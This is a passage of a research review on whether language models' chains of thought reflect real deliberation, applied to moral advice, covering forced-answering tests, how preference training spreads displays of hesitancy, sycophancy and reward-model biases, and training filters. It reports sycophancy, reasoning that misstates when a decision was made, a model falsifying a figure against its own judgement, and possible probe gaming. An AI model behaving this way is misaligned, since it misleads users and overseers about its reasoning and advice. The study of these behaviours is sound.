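They tested whether confabulated steps mattered by cutting the chain at one of them and making the model answer. The model was right 7.8 percentage points more often than when they cut the same chain at a random step. That comparison favors the confabulated steps, because they had picked the one at which the correct answer was most probable. The advantage was 2.8 points over a cut one or two steps away. In another test, replacing the text of a confabulated step with text from an unrelated chain changed accuracy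 by only 0.2 points, while doing the same elsewhere in the chain lowered it by about 2 points.

These results suggest that many confabulated steps contribute little to the answer, but not that the model had always settled on an answer before writing them. A step counts as confabulated if there is a mismatch and the probability is flat, and the probability can be flat because the model is making no progress. About 85% of these steps came from responses in which the model had not committed to an answer at least two steps before the text gave it. But in a sample of 1,704 confabulated steps, the average probability of the correct answer was 0.85, so the model had probably already committed to an answer before writing many of them.

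Cutting the reasoning off at a confabulated step helped on logic puzzles and on a broad test of knowledge, but made no difference on GPQA-Diamond or on the mathematics problems in MATH-500. This fits the finding by Boppana and colleagues that performative reasoning is more common on easier questions. All nine models were fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

A chain of thought can help a model find the answer even if it is a poor record of when the model settled on that answer. Li and colleagues also tested five of the models without a chain of thought, and the average accuracy of those five was 27.0% without one and 68.6% with one.

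### Adapting the test to moral advice

Li and colleagues' method needs a correct answer, and the question of whether to report a friend may not have one. The methods in *Reasoning Theater* are easier to adapt because they predict the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct. But they need a short list of options, and moral advice seldom takes that form. A researcher could reduce the advice about the bookkeeper to A (report) or B (keep quiet), but the model might settle on A and then work out how to report. Although that later reasoning would not change the choice, it could be the most useful part of the chain.

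Researchers also can't use accuracy to tell which moral dilemmas are hard for a model, as they can when comparing recall questions with hard science questions. They would have to sort dilemmas by how often the model's verdict changes when they repeat or reword the question.

Within those limits, researchers could use forced answering to test a claim such as "I am torn between reporting her and keeping quiet". Suppose a model writes five paragraphs about the bookkeeper, and researchers stop it after each one and make it choose between A and B 100 times. The invented figures below show the share of forced answers that were A.

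| Chain | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performed struggle | 96% | 97% | 96% | 98% | 97% |
| Real change | 55% | 48% | 62% | 80% | 93% |

If the model writes "I am torn" throughout the first chain, it is performing the struggle. Chance could easily produce the movements between 96% and 98% in 100 answers. In the second chain, the drop from 55% to 48% could also be chance, but the rise to 93% could not. "I am torn" would accurately describe the model's position in the second paragraph but not in the fifth. Even in the first chain, the figures contradict only the claim that the choice is close, not the claim that it is painful.

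The researchers should also swap the order of the options, generate the whole chain many times, and force a choice before the first paragraph, as *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) does. A model might choose A 97% of the time after the first paragraph of one chain and B 97% of the time after the first paragraph of another. The model would then have no consistent answer across runs, even though each chain settled on one almost at once. "I am torn" would be false as a description of the later paragraphs, but it could still warn the user that another run might have produced the opposite advice.

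To find out whether "I am torn" is informative in general, researchers would need to force answers to many dilemmas and see whether the phrase appears more often when those answers are divided. They could also delete the phrase and let the model continue. If the later choices changed, the phrase would have influenced the decision, whether or not it revealed anything about the model's state.

### Experiments on moral dilemmas and other choices

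The closest existing experiment is Google DeepMind's *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026), which gave models everyday dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises you for a colleague's analysis, and you will lose a raise if you correct the mistake. The models recommended honesty about 80% of the time when they had to answer immediately, and more often when they reasoned first.

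The researchers also made the models choose an option after every sentence of reasoning, and found that the models settled on a recommendation long before they stopped writing. This analysis covered only dilemmas in which reasoning had changed the model's immediate answer. It therefore shows that reasoning can continue well after a real change in the answer, but not how often the answer was settled from the start. In some cases, the instruction to reason changed the answer before the model had written any reasoning.

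The paper includes two reasoning chains from Google's Gemma 3 27B. In one, the model starts by calling the dilemma "genuinely tough", and in the other it describes "a profoundly difficult situation with no easy answer". Yuan and colleagues didn't compare such phrases with the forced answers, so we don't know whether the model used them more often when it was undecided.

They did test whether the reasoning revealed the coming recommendation. Gemini 3 Flash read the same Gemma model's reasoning chains, cut off just before the decision. It predicted about 97% of the honest recommendations but only 53% of the deceptive ones, which is about chance. Yet Gemma assigned more than 90% probability to its recommendations in both cases. Many chains were balanced lists of pros and cons, which can make a model look undecided when it is about to give a confident answer.

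Two other papers study related questions but do not test this one. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* used a model to judge whether a verdict appeared in the first third of a moral analysis, which shows where the text states the verdict but not when the model reached it. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared the moral verdicts of five models with and without extended thinking, but did not examine what happens between the start and end of the reasoning chain.

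Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, compared the wording of models' reasoning with its effect on whether they helped with a request or refused it. They looked for places where the reasoning of four open models swung between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards helping. They cut the reasoning before and after each swing and generated 100 final responses from each point. Between 71% and 92% of the swings, depending on the model, had no statistically significant effect on the decision. About three quarters of the swings occurred when at least 95% of the responses already reached the same decision.

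Most swings had no significant effect on the decision. Of those that did, 87% to 98% moved it in the direction the text suggested. However, many requests to an assistant are plainly harmless or plainly harmful, and a model has less reason to stay undecided about those than about the bookkeeper case.

A fluent argument for a decision is weak evidence that the argument led to it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models deciding whether to use a software tool. They could sometimes predict the decision before the reasoning began. When they altered a model's activations to push it towards the opposite decision, the reasoning often justified the new decision.

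Reasoning contributes more to the answer in some other settings. Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had a 14-billion-parameter model play 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or to profit at the other's expense. They made the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning. Its choice typically settled only 98% of the way through, after it had inferred what kind of opponent it faced.

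This is nearly the opposite of the pattern on MMLU, and choosing between cooperation and self-interest is closer to a moral choice than answering an MMLU question is. But real deliberation could make the model's judgement worse. One opponent copied the model's previous move. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model ended up misidentifying this opponent, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in its chain of thought.

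Reasoning about what is at stake can also change a moral choice. For *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson asked models which action was right and, separately, what they would do in that position. In one scenario, a hospital administrator can falsify the average waiting time to win a bonus that will save three jobs, including her own. OLMo-3-7B judged the honest figure right but entered the false one in 20 of 32 runs when it had to answer immediately. Across the scenarios used for this comparison, it acted against its own judgement in about one in five.

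Both OLMo-3 and Llama 3.1 8B acted against their own judgement less often after reasoning about the stakes than after an equally long task with no moral content. So the content of the reasoning must have mattered, not just its length. But the reasoning moved OLMo-3 towards obeying a written rule even when obeying it would harm someone who wasn't present. If an assistant's reasoning about the bookkeeper did change its advice, it might only have brought that advice closer to the charity's written policy, whether or not the policy suited her case.

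## Whether training on human preferences rewards the display

A model that writes "I am torn" when its answer is already settled learned to do so in training. People usually suspect preference training, because the raters who compare answers may prefer advice that seems to have taken the adviser some effort. Training can turn even a slight preference into a large change in what the model writes.

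### How a slight preference grows

Developers commonly fit a reward model's scores to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. Suppose raters compare many matched pairs about dilemmas like the bookkeeper's and choose the version with "I find this hard" 55% of the time. The extra reward for the display, *d*, is then

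*d* = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20.

The developers next train the assistant to write answers that score well, but they penalise it for drifting too far from the model they started with, because a model that chases the score alone will exploit the reward model's mistakes. Let *b* be the strength of this penalty. At the best trade-off between score and drift, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(*r*/*b*). If the display adds *d* to the score of any answer that contains it, then

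new odds of the display = old odds × e^(*d*/*b*).

With *b* = 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4-fold. A display that used to appear in 10% of answers had odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. The new odds are about 0.83, so it now appears in about 45% of answers, although raters chose against it nearly as often as they chose it. The result depends heavily on the penalty:

| Penalty *b* | Odds multiplied by | Answers with the display (10% before training) |
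|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 86% |

The calculation assumes that the formula describes raters' choices, that the reward model has learned them exactly, that the display is worth the same 0.20 in every answer, and that training reaches the best trade-off. Real training only approximates these conditions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a more general rule, in which the display's value can vary from answer to answer. The odds are then multiplied by the average of e^(*r*/*b*) among answers with the display, divided by the same average among answers without it. When the penalty is weak, a few answers with exceptionally high scores dominate these averages. A display can therefore spread because it appears in those few answers, even if answers that contain it score lower on average.

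Training multiplies the starting model's odds of writing "I find this hard", so if those odds are zero, they stay at zero whatever the reward.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether selecting answers by reward increases or decreases *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. They used questions in which the user states a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions, and the corrections scored higher on the rest. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers increased, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on the first group of questions and less often on the rest.

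### What raters like and what reward models learn

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used nearly matched pairs of answers. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, such as flattery, jargon or vagueness, and then rewrote the result without it. Because the model had rewritten both versions, they differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature.

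People chose the flattering version about half the time. Four reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, but three commercial models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. With only 100 pairs, the human figure could be off by ten percentage points, so people could still have a preference of the size in the example. The flattery was also crude ("You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!"), and a subtler compliment might have done better.

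The results for jargon show how a reward model can exaggerate raters' preferences. In a sample of the data used to train the four reward models, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none, close to the 55% in the example. On the controlled pairs, the reward models favoured jargon much more than people did, and their choices differed from the human majority's on more than half the pairs. In ordinary data, an answer with jargon may also be better informed, so a rater can choose it for its content while the reward model learns to reward the vocabulary. The same could happen with moral hesitancy. If answers that call a dilemma hard also tend to give better reasons, a reward model could learn to reward the phrase even if no rater liked it.

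There is better evidence that raters favour warmth. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which introduced tests for excessive regard for the user's self-image, examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. Preferred answers contained significantly more emotional validation than rejected ones but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, which suggests that raters were responding to tone more than to agreement.

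Critics object that the validation score treats ordinary kindness as sycophancy. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reports that the score counted most warm replies as validating even when they also told the user he was at fault. This makes the score a weaker test of sycophancy but a more useful one of whether raters reward the display of warmth apart from the verdict.

The preference is probably modest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections and found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but there were many ties, and the differences were often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The preference also depends on who is choosing. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scored how strongly raters favoured various traits, with zero meaning no preference. Politeness scored 0.14 and 0.15 in two collections but 0.01 in votes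 from a public chatbot arena. Longer answers scored between 0.16 and 0.34 in all three, so raters rewarded length more consistently than politeness. Votes can also depend on things outside the text. Chen and colleagues found that the same words won more often when they were streamed.

### The penalty for doubt

Reward models usually score an answer lower when it expresses doubt. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of answers that differed only in wording, such as one that began "The answer is" and another that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model should score the plain version higher when the answer is right and the hedged version higher when it is wrong. All five scored the plain version higher even when the answer was wrong. They also often scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged right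 one. Hedging the right answer reduced their accuracy at identifying it by an average of 22.6%.

One of the five models had already shown this bias in *Relying on the Unreliable*. When it scored short openings, such as "I think it's", in reply to questions about capital cities, it gave plain wording an average of 4.03, confident wording 0.82 and hedged wording −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged wording means that plain wording should win 99.7% of comparisons. The people whose choices had trained the model were far less one-sided, with hedges appearing in 4.47% of the answers they chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. The model normally scores full answers, not short openings, which may explain some of the gap but probably not all of it.

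Raters also slightly preferred plain wording to confident wording such as "I'm certain", and so did the reward model. An assistant trained on such choices would learn to leave out its doubts rather than announce its confidence, and users would take the lack of stated doubt as certainty.

In personal advice, though, the preference may be reversed. *ELEPHANT* found that the preferred answers in the data it examined contained more validation and more indirect language. Someone who asks what to do about a friend may welcome the tact of "you might consider talking to her first," which a question about the capital of Mauritania doesn't call for. An indirect suggestion also doesn't necessarily express doubt, since an adviser can be sure of the advice and still put it gently.

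AI judges can reward hedging too. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about images and was trained on another AI's preferences. After training, the model used "appears to be" and similar phrases about twice as often across three tests, and "seems to be" about four times as often. The judge may have penalized invented details, and a hedged description is less likely to be flatly wrong.

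"I find this hard" combines these features. A reader may hear concern for the people involved, which raters of personal advice tend to like, or uncertainty about the answer, which reward models tend to penalise. Adding up the separate results doesn't show whether the phrase would raise or lower the reward, or by how much. A reward model that scored concern highly and penalised uncertainty would favour a sentence such as "My heart goes out to you both, and you should report it", which expresses concern without doubt.

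Rewarding agreement can do more harm than rewarding tone. When Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that the reward models could otherwise answer correctly, the models favoured the user's answer on 24% to 63% of them. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, models trained with rewards for empathy sided with users who were at fault 6 to 25 percentage points more often. These models were already warm before the training, and their validation scores hardly rose. Other drawbacks of warmth training vary with the task, the model and the method, according to *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026).

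### Other places a display can come from

Even if raters reward moral hesitancy, a model may have learned it before they saw any of its answers. People write about hard choices in novels, letters and advice columns, and a model that predicts such text will learn to call a choice hard. Dickerson and colleagues treat a person's indecision as a possible sign of unresolved conflict, but a model can learn the words from people who are conflicted without being conflicted itself.

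A second source of the display is instruction tuning, in which the assistant learns to imitate example answers. If the staff or the model that wrote those examples opened every reply to a moral question with a sympathetic sentence, the assistant will tend to do the same, even if no one ever compared that opening with another.

Developers may also ask for the display in written guidelines on a model's character, for example by telling the model to acknowledge the weight of a moral decision. Staff may follow these guidelines when they write example answers, an AI judge may apply them when it compares answers, and the developer may add them to the instructions that accompany every conversation.

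The last source is training for reasoning, which rewards correct final answers and often produces long chains of thought. If chains that contain the word "wait" lead to correct answers more often, the word can become common without being rewarded directly.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of 120 models and checkpoints, using mathematics problems. In 18 cases, developers had applied this kind of reinforcement learning directly to a model that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but only one of the 18 took up the word. One model went from solving 10.8% of the problems to 91.4%, and wrote "wait" four times in more than two million word fragments. By contrast, 13 of 14 models took it up when developers trained them to imitate written reasoning that already contained it.

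Reinforcement learning can make a model say "wait" more often once it already uses the word. In OLMo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and intermediate versions, "wait" was almost absent after the main stage of pretraining. It appeared about four times per 1,000 word fragments after a later stage that included reasoning text. Reinforcement learning applied directly to that model raised the rate from 5.1 to 12.7. The multiplication of odds would produce such an increase, though the reward here was for correct answers, not for anything people liked. The effect also depends on the method: *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that one common form of reinforcement learning markedly reduced such phrases.

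Kou and colleagues also planted arithmetic errors in OLMo 3's reasoning to see whether words like "wait" followed. After reinforcement learning, the model was better at using these words to distinguish errors from correct steps, but it also used them more often when nothing was wrong. The same training can therefore make a display both more informative and more overused.

### Comparing a model before and after

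Researchers can separate some of these explanations if developers release a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model, after each stage of training. They can give every checkpoint the same dilemmas and count how often it calls the choice hard. If the pretrained model already does this often, it probably learned to do so from the text it was trained to predict. A jump after instruction tuning would suggest that the example answers taught it. A jump after preference training would suggest the choices between answers did, and a jump after the last stage would suggest the rewards for correct reasoning did. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists several open models that allow this comparison, including OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5.

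*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for sycophancy, but nobody appears to have made it for moral hesitancy. The paper tested three open models at every stage of training. One of its three tests came from *ELEPHANT* and averaged how often a model validated the user's feelings, avoided direct guidance, or accepted a questionable premise.

| Model | Pretrained | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Released |
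|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Nearly all of the increase came before preference training. Across all three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. The pretrained models needed a different prompt format, and the researchers scored only their coherent replies, so the first jump in the table may be partly an artefact. The scores in the later columns don't have this problem, and they change little.

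Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data contributes more to sycophancy than human preferences do. The table supports this for sycophancy overall, but that score averages warmth, indirectness and accepted premises, so it doesn't reliably show how any one display changed. If preference training made a model warmer but less hesitant, the average could stay the same.

*Relying on the Unreliable*, an older comparison of doubt alone, did find a change at this stage. A pretrained GPT-3 model and an instruction-tuned relative both expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the version with preference training expressed certainty more often. But OpenAI never released the full training data for these models, so outsiders can't rule out other differences between them.

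Other tests of the open models also found a larger role for preference training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during this stage. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), the effect of a user's stated opinion on a larger OLMo model rose from 19 to 42 points during preference training, the sharpest rise among the four model families tested. Yang and colleagues' figures for OLMo 3 7B also rise at this stage, but only by two to four points. The same training can look harmless or harmful depending on how researchers measure agreement.

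Preference training can spread a display that no person or model preferred. In one batch of 125,000 answer pairs used in OLMo 3's preference training, a large model's answer was always labelled as preferred and a much smaller model's as rejected. In another batch of the same size, a GPT model judged the answers. No person chose the preferred answers in either batch. When the researchers repeated the training with each batch alone, the pairs labelled by model size produced more sycophantic agreement than the pairs GPT had judged. The assistant apparently learned to imitate whatever separated the large model from the small one, including its agreeableness.

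A developer may also take example answers from a model that has already been through preference training. During instruction tuning, the new model would then learn the preferences of the earlier model's raters. Comparing checkpoints would correctly show that the display came from the examples, but human preferences would still be the original cause.

The largest comparison, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of development on moral questions. The researchers gave each checkpoint a short confession, such as having put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and a verdict they had written as the model's first answer. The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict.

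Most models already gave in to user disagreement before instruction tuning. In OLMo 3 7B, disagreement raised the chance that the model changed its verdict by 24 percentage points at the end of the main pretraining stage, and by 59 points soon after the developers began adding instructions and answers to the training text. Between the pretrained and released versions of each model, this effect typically changed by 11 points, rising in some models and falling in others.

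Yet the later stages of training largely determined *which* confessions a model would give way on. Huang and Cai tried to predict this for Tülu 3 8B from other checkpoints, after allowing for verdicts that changed even without pressure. Using the model's own checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error, compared with 19% for a model trained differently from the same pretrained base.

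Preference training could leave "I find this hard" in 40% of answers, the same share as before, while moving it from dilemmas where the model's verdict is unstable to dilemmas where the user is upset. Researchers who compare checkpoints should therefore record which dilemmas receive the phrase and how stable the model's verdict on each dilemma is at each checkpoint.

### Measuring the reward for moral hesitancy

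No published study seems to have measured the reward for moral hesitancy itself. This would be easy to test, at least in reward models, because they can score thousands of answers without human readers.

Researchers could start with several hundred dilemmas and find out, by repeating and rewording each one, whether the assistant's verdict on it is open or settled. For each dilemma they would write one reply that recommends acting and one that recommends holding back, each with its reasons. Every reply would then appear in five versions that differ only in the opening:

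| Version | Opening |
|---|---|
| Plain | None |
| Filler | "Here is what I would do." |
| Hesitancy | "I find this hard." |
| Warmth | "I'm sorry you're facing this." |
| Doubt | "I'm not sure about this." |

The difference in score between the hesitant version and the filler version is *d*, which excludes any reward for adding a sentence. Comparing *d* with the rewards for warmth and doubt would suggest whether the reward model scores the hesitant phrase as warmth or as doubt. Each opening would need several wordings, because a reward model may score a particular string of words high or low for reasons that don't generalise.

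People should judge the same pairs, since a reward model can exaggerate human preferences or introduce ones that people don't have. Some of them should judge replies to their own dilemmas. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training rewards agreement more when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, because she then favours the reply that matches her beliefs. Askers and outside raters might also differ over hesitancy. The woman at the charity could find "I find this hard" comforting, while a paid stranger finds it unnecessary. The researchers would need about 780 choices to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true preference of 55% from indifference, and more if each person judges several pairs.

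The most useful result would be how much raters' preference for the hesitant version differs between open and settled dilemmas. Suppose *b* = 0.1 and an assistant starts by writing the phrase in 10% of its answers to both kinds. If raters choose the hesitant version 55% of the time for both, the phrase will spread to 45% of answers to each, and users will learn nothing from it. If they choose it 55% of the time on open dilemmas but only 45% of the time on settled ones, it will rise to 45% on the first and fall to about 1.5% on the second. Training would then make the phrase a good guide to how open a question is. But raters can produce that result only if they can tell which dilemmas are open for the model, and they can't tell that from a single reply.

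## Discouraging the display without silencing real doubt

Someone comparing two answers can't see whether a model was still undecided when it wrote "I am torn". Researchers with access to the model can often find out with forced answering or a probe, and can build that measurement into training. Parekh and Goyal (2026) did this in *Drop the Act* for problems with checkable answers.

### Filtering reasoning that comes after the answer

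Parekh and Goyal divided each chain of thought into steps, stopped the model after every step and made it answer. The *commitment point* is the first step after which the forced answer is correct, and every later step counts as performative. If a chain has *T* steps and the commitment point is step *c*, its performative share is

(*T* − *c*) / (*T* − 1).

A ten-step chain that first yields the correct answer after step 4 scores 6/9, or 0.67. A chain that never yields the correct answer has no commitment point and scores zero.

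They used these labels to train a probe once, on a frozen copy of the original model. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained wrote eight attempts at each problem and received a reward for each correct one. The frozen copy processed every attempt, and the probe estimated how likely each step was to be performative. If the average reached a threshold (0.2 for programming, 0.5 for the other tasks), the attempt received no reward and the model did not learn from it directly.

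Suppose six of the eight attempts are correct and the probe flags three of those six. Ordinary training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, here 0.75, and makes the better attempts more likely. With the filter, the average falls to 0.375, so training pushes the model towards the three remaining correct attempts more than twice as strongly. Training neither reinforces nor directly penalizes the flagged attempts, which run on, so the model learns from correct attempts that stop sooner.

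Setting the commitment point at the first correct answer, rather than the first answer, preserves self-correction. In one problem, Polly throws a javelin at a dragon, and the model has to work out how far outside the dragon's reach she can stand. If stopped after the first step, the model answers 1,200 feet, the range of the javelin. In the second step, it subtracts the dragon's reach of 1,000 feet and gets the correct answer, 200. Only the third step, which repeats this, counts as performative.

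The definition counts a check made after the correct answer as performative, although the model can't know beforehand that the check will find nothing. If the model had doubted the 200, recalculated and got 200 again, the recalculation would have counted. The definition also misses cases where a model settles on a wrong answer immediately and argues for it at length.

### Results by task

The table compares ordinary reinforcement learning with the filtered version. The flagged figures are shares of chains, except for software tools, where they are the average share of planning blocks within a chain.

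| Task | Flagged, ordinary | Flagged, filtered | Correct, ordinary | Correct, filtered | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (500 problems) | 0.6% | 0% | 77.8% | 83.0% | −19% |
| Programming (131 problems) | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% | −4% |
| Software tools (68 tasks) | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% | −18% |
| General knowledge (500 questions) | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% | +5% |

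The paper's headline result is a reduction of 11% to 100% in flagged chains, but the 100% is a fall from three chains to none. Only the reduction in programming is clearly too large to be chance. Even there, the filter mostly removed the most blatant cases. A chain counts as flagged in this table if its probe score is at least 0.9. With a cutoff of 0.05, the programming figure falls from 48.9% to 40.5%.

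The effect on accuracy in programming is unclear. The paper's main table shows a rise from 30% to 37%, but those figures are the best scores the two models reached during training. On the final test, the filtered model solved fewer problems than the ordinary one, 24 compared with 28. Parekh and Goyal acknowledge the discrepancy. They also ran each kind of training only once, so nobody knows how much the results vary between runs.

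They also acknowledge that the main measure uses the same probe that shaped the training, so a model could score well by learning to satisfy the probe. Their checks make this less likely, though no people judged the chains. GPT-4.1, which saw no probe scores, judged 49% of the ordinary programming chains to be faithful and 73% of the filtered ones. When a model compared chains side by side, it found the ordinary one more padded in 57% to 72% of pairs, depending on the task. The figure for school mathematics was 71%, so the filter may have changed more there than the three flagged chains suggest.

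Rewarding brevity alone did not work. When Parekh and Goyal added a small penalty for every character, the programming chains became shorter, but the flagged share rose to 37.4%.

Other methods also try to separate useful second thoughts from useless ones. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) compare each provisional answer in a chain of reasoning with the correct one, then credit only the stretches of reasoning that lead towards it. This method averaged 59.45% accuracy on competition mathematics, against 58.1% and 56.95% for two standard methods. *ROM* (2026) describes a detector that stops a model while it is writing. Training the detector on examples in which a wrong answer becomes right made it less likely to interrupt real corrections.

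If developers penalised words such as "wait", they would lose some information, because Boppana and colleagues give evidence that second thoughts often track genuine uncertainty. These words don't guarantee quality, though. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning models correct themselves and admit uncertainty more than other models do, but these are not the behaviours most closely associated with correct answers. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) argues that self-correction is a real ability only when it rests on something concrete, such as a tool's output or a retrieved fact.

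### Choosing a target for moral advice

The filter needs a correct answer, which the bookkeeper case may not have. Developers could define commitment as the point where the model's forced answers settle on its final verdict. But advice on how to approach the friend might come after that point, and the filter would treat it as padding. The filter would also reward a model for settling later, even if the delay didn't improve the advice.

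A better target would be false claims about whether the model is undecided. The filter could drop attempts that include "I am torn between reporting her and keeping quiet" when 97% of the forced answers agree, and attempts that include "this one is clear" when the forced answers split evenly. Without the second rule, the model could most easily avoid the filter by never expressing doubt.

Parekh and Goyal warn that a badly chosen target could remove useful uncertainty, safety considerations or refusals, and they call the choice of target "a value judgment". A probe that had learned to recognise hesitant wording, regardless of the model's internal state, would be a bad target.

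### What developers' rules ask for

OpenAI also publishes rules for how its models should behave, the *Model Spec* (2025), and trains the models to follow them. The version of 27 October 2025 has several rules against performed displays. The assistant "should not pretend to be human or have feelings", and its purpose is "to help the user, not flatter them". It should avoid "excessive hedging" and give "straightforward, unambiguous answers" to questions with no moral ambiguity. In the example of a bad reply, the assistant is asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports and calls it "a complex question". The *Model Spec* also treats a visible correction as a minor fault, as when the assistant first names Sydney as the capital of Australia and then changes its answer to Canberra.

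The document asks the assistant to be honest by "explaining its thinking clearly". But some models' full chains of thought stay hidden, and users see at most a summary. OpenAI says it hides the chains because they may contain content that breaks its rules and because competitors could benefit from them.

The assistant should express uncertainty whenever this "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", especially when much is at stake. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking implies that hedging is worthwhile only above some risk of error. Suppose hedging a right answer costs the user 1 unit of value and hedging a wrong one saves her 4. If *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, hedging pays when

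4*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 20%.

Fein and colleagues found that the public reward models they tested often scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged right one, which reverses part of this ranking. Training an assistant with such a model would work against the written rule.

OpenAI wants the assistant to present opinions as subjective rather than uncertain. In the bookkeeper case, "I would report it, though some people would put the friendship first" fits this guidance better than "I'm not sure".

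Anthropic has published a constitution for its model Claude. According to Anthropic's announcement, the constitution sets high standards of honesty, and Claude should speak "frankly and from a place of genuine care" and handle moral uncertainty with nuance and sensitivity. Claude also uses the constitution to rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train later versions of Claude on those rankings.

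Rules like these could produce displays of hesitancy. A model that ranks two replies for care or sensitivity sees only the text, so it may rank the one with "I find this hard" higher, whether or not the model that wrote it was unsure. OpenAI's document could also encourage such displays, because it praises "acknowledging the complexities of ethical tradeoffs". One of its approved replies, to a user who has cheated on a girlfriend, opens with "I'm really sorry you're going through this" and continues with what the assistant "can imagine" the user feels. This is ordinary politeness, but a model trained on many such examples could learn to open every reply that way.

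Developers could reduce the risk by asking the model for something specific to each case. For example, the instruction "State the strongest reason against your advice" is harder to satisfy with a stock sentence than "Acknowledge the complexity".

Written rules don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well they follow it. OpenAI also revised the rules in December 2025 and August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, and the second revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". In the same notes, OpenAI reports that a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", but it gives no figures on whether the update also removed useful caveats.

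### Correcting the preference data

Developers can counteract a reward model's learned preference for a display by adding matched pairs to its training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for the five features they studied, including flattery, jargon and vagueness, and labelled the answer with the exaggerated feature as the worse one in every added pair. After further training on these pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 32.5% of cases, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often the models and people chose the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The models did about as well as before on a standard test.

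Labelling the display as worse every time can overshoot. Suppose raters judge 1,000 matched pairs and choose the version with "I find this hard" in 550. Adding 100 pairs in which it always loses makes 550 wins and 550 losses, so the display earns nothing. Adding 500 makes 550 wins and 950 losses, and the reward for the display becomes

*d* = ln(550 / 950) ≈ −0.55.

With a drift penalty of *b* = 0.1, an assistant that used to write the phrase in 10% of its answers would write it in about 0.05%. The phrase would nearly disappear from answers to open dilemmas as well as settled ones.

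Developers who want the phrase to be informative could test the assistant on repeated and reworded versions of each dilemma, then label the hesitant response in each pair as better if the assistant's verdict changes and worse if it doesn't. Human raters can't see whether the verdict would change. But the reward model would have to learn to predict this from the text alone, and further training could make some verdicts more stable and others less so. Developers would therefore need to repeat the tests from time to time.

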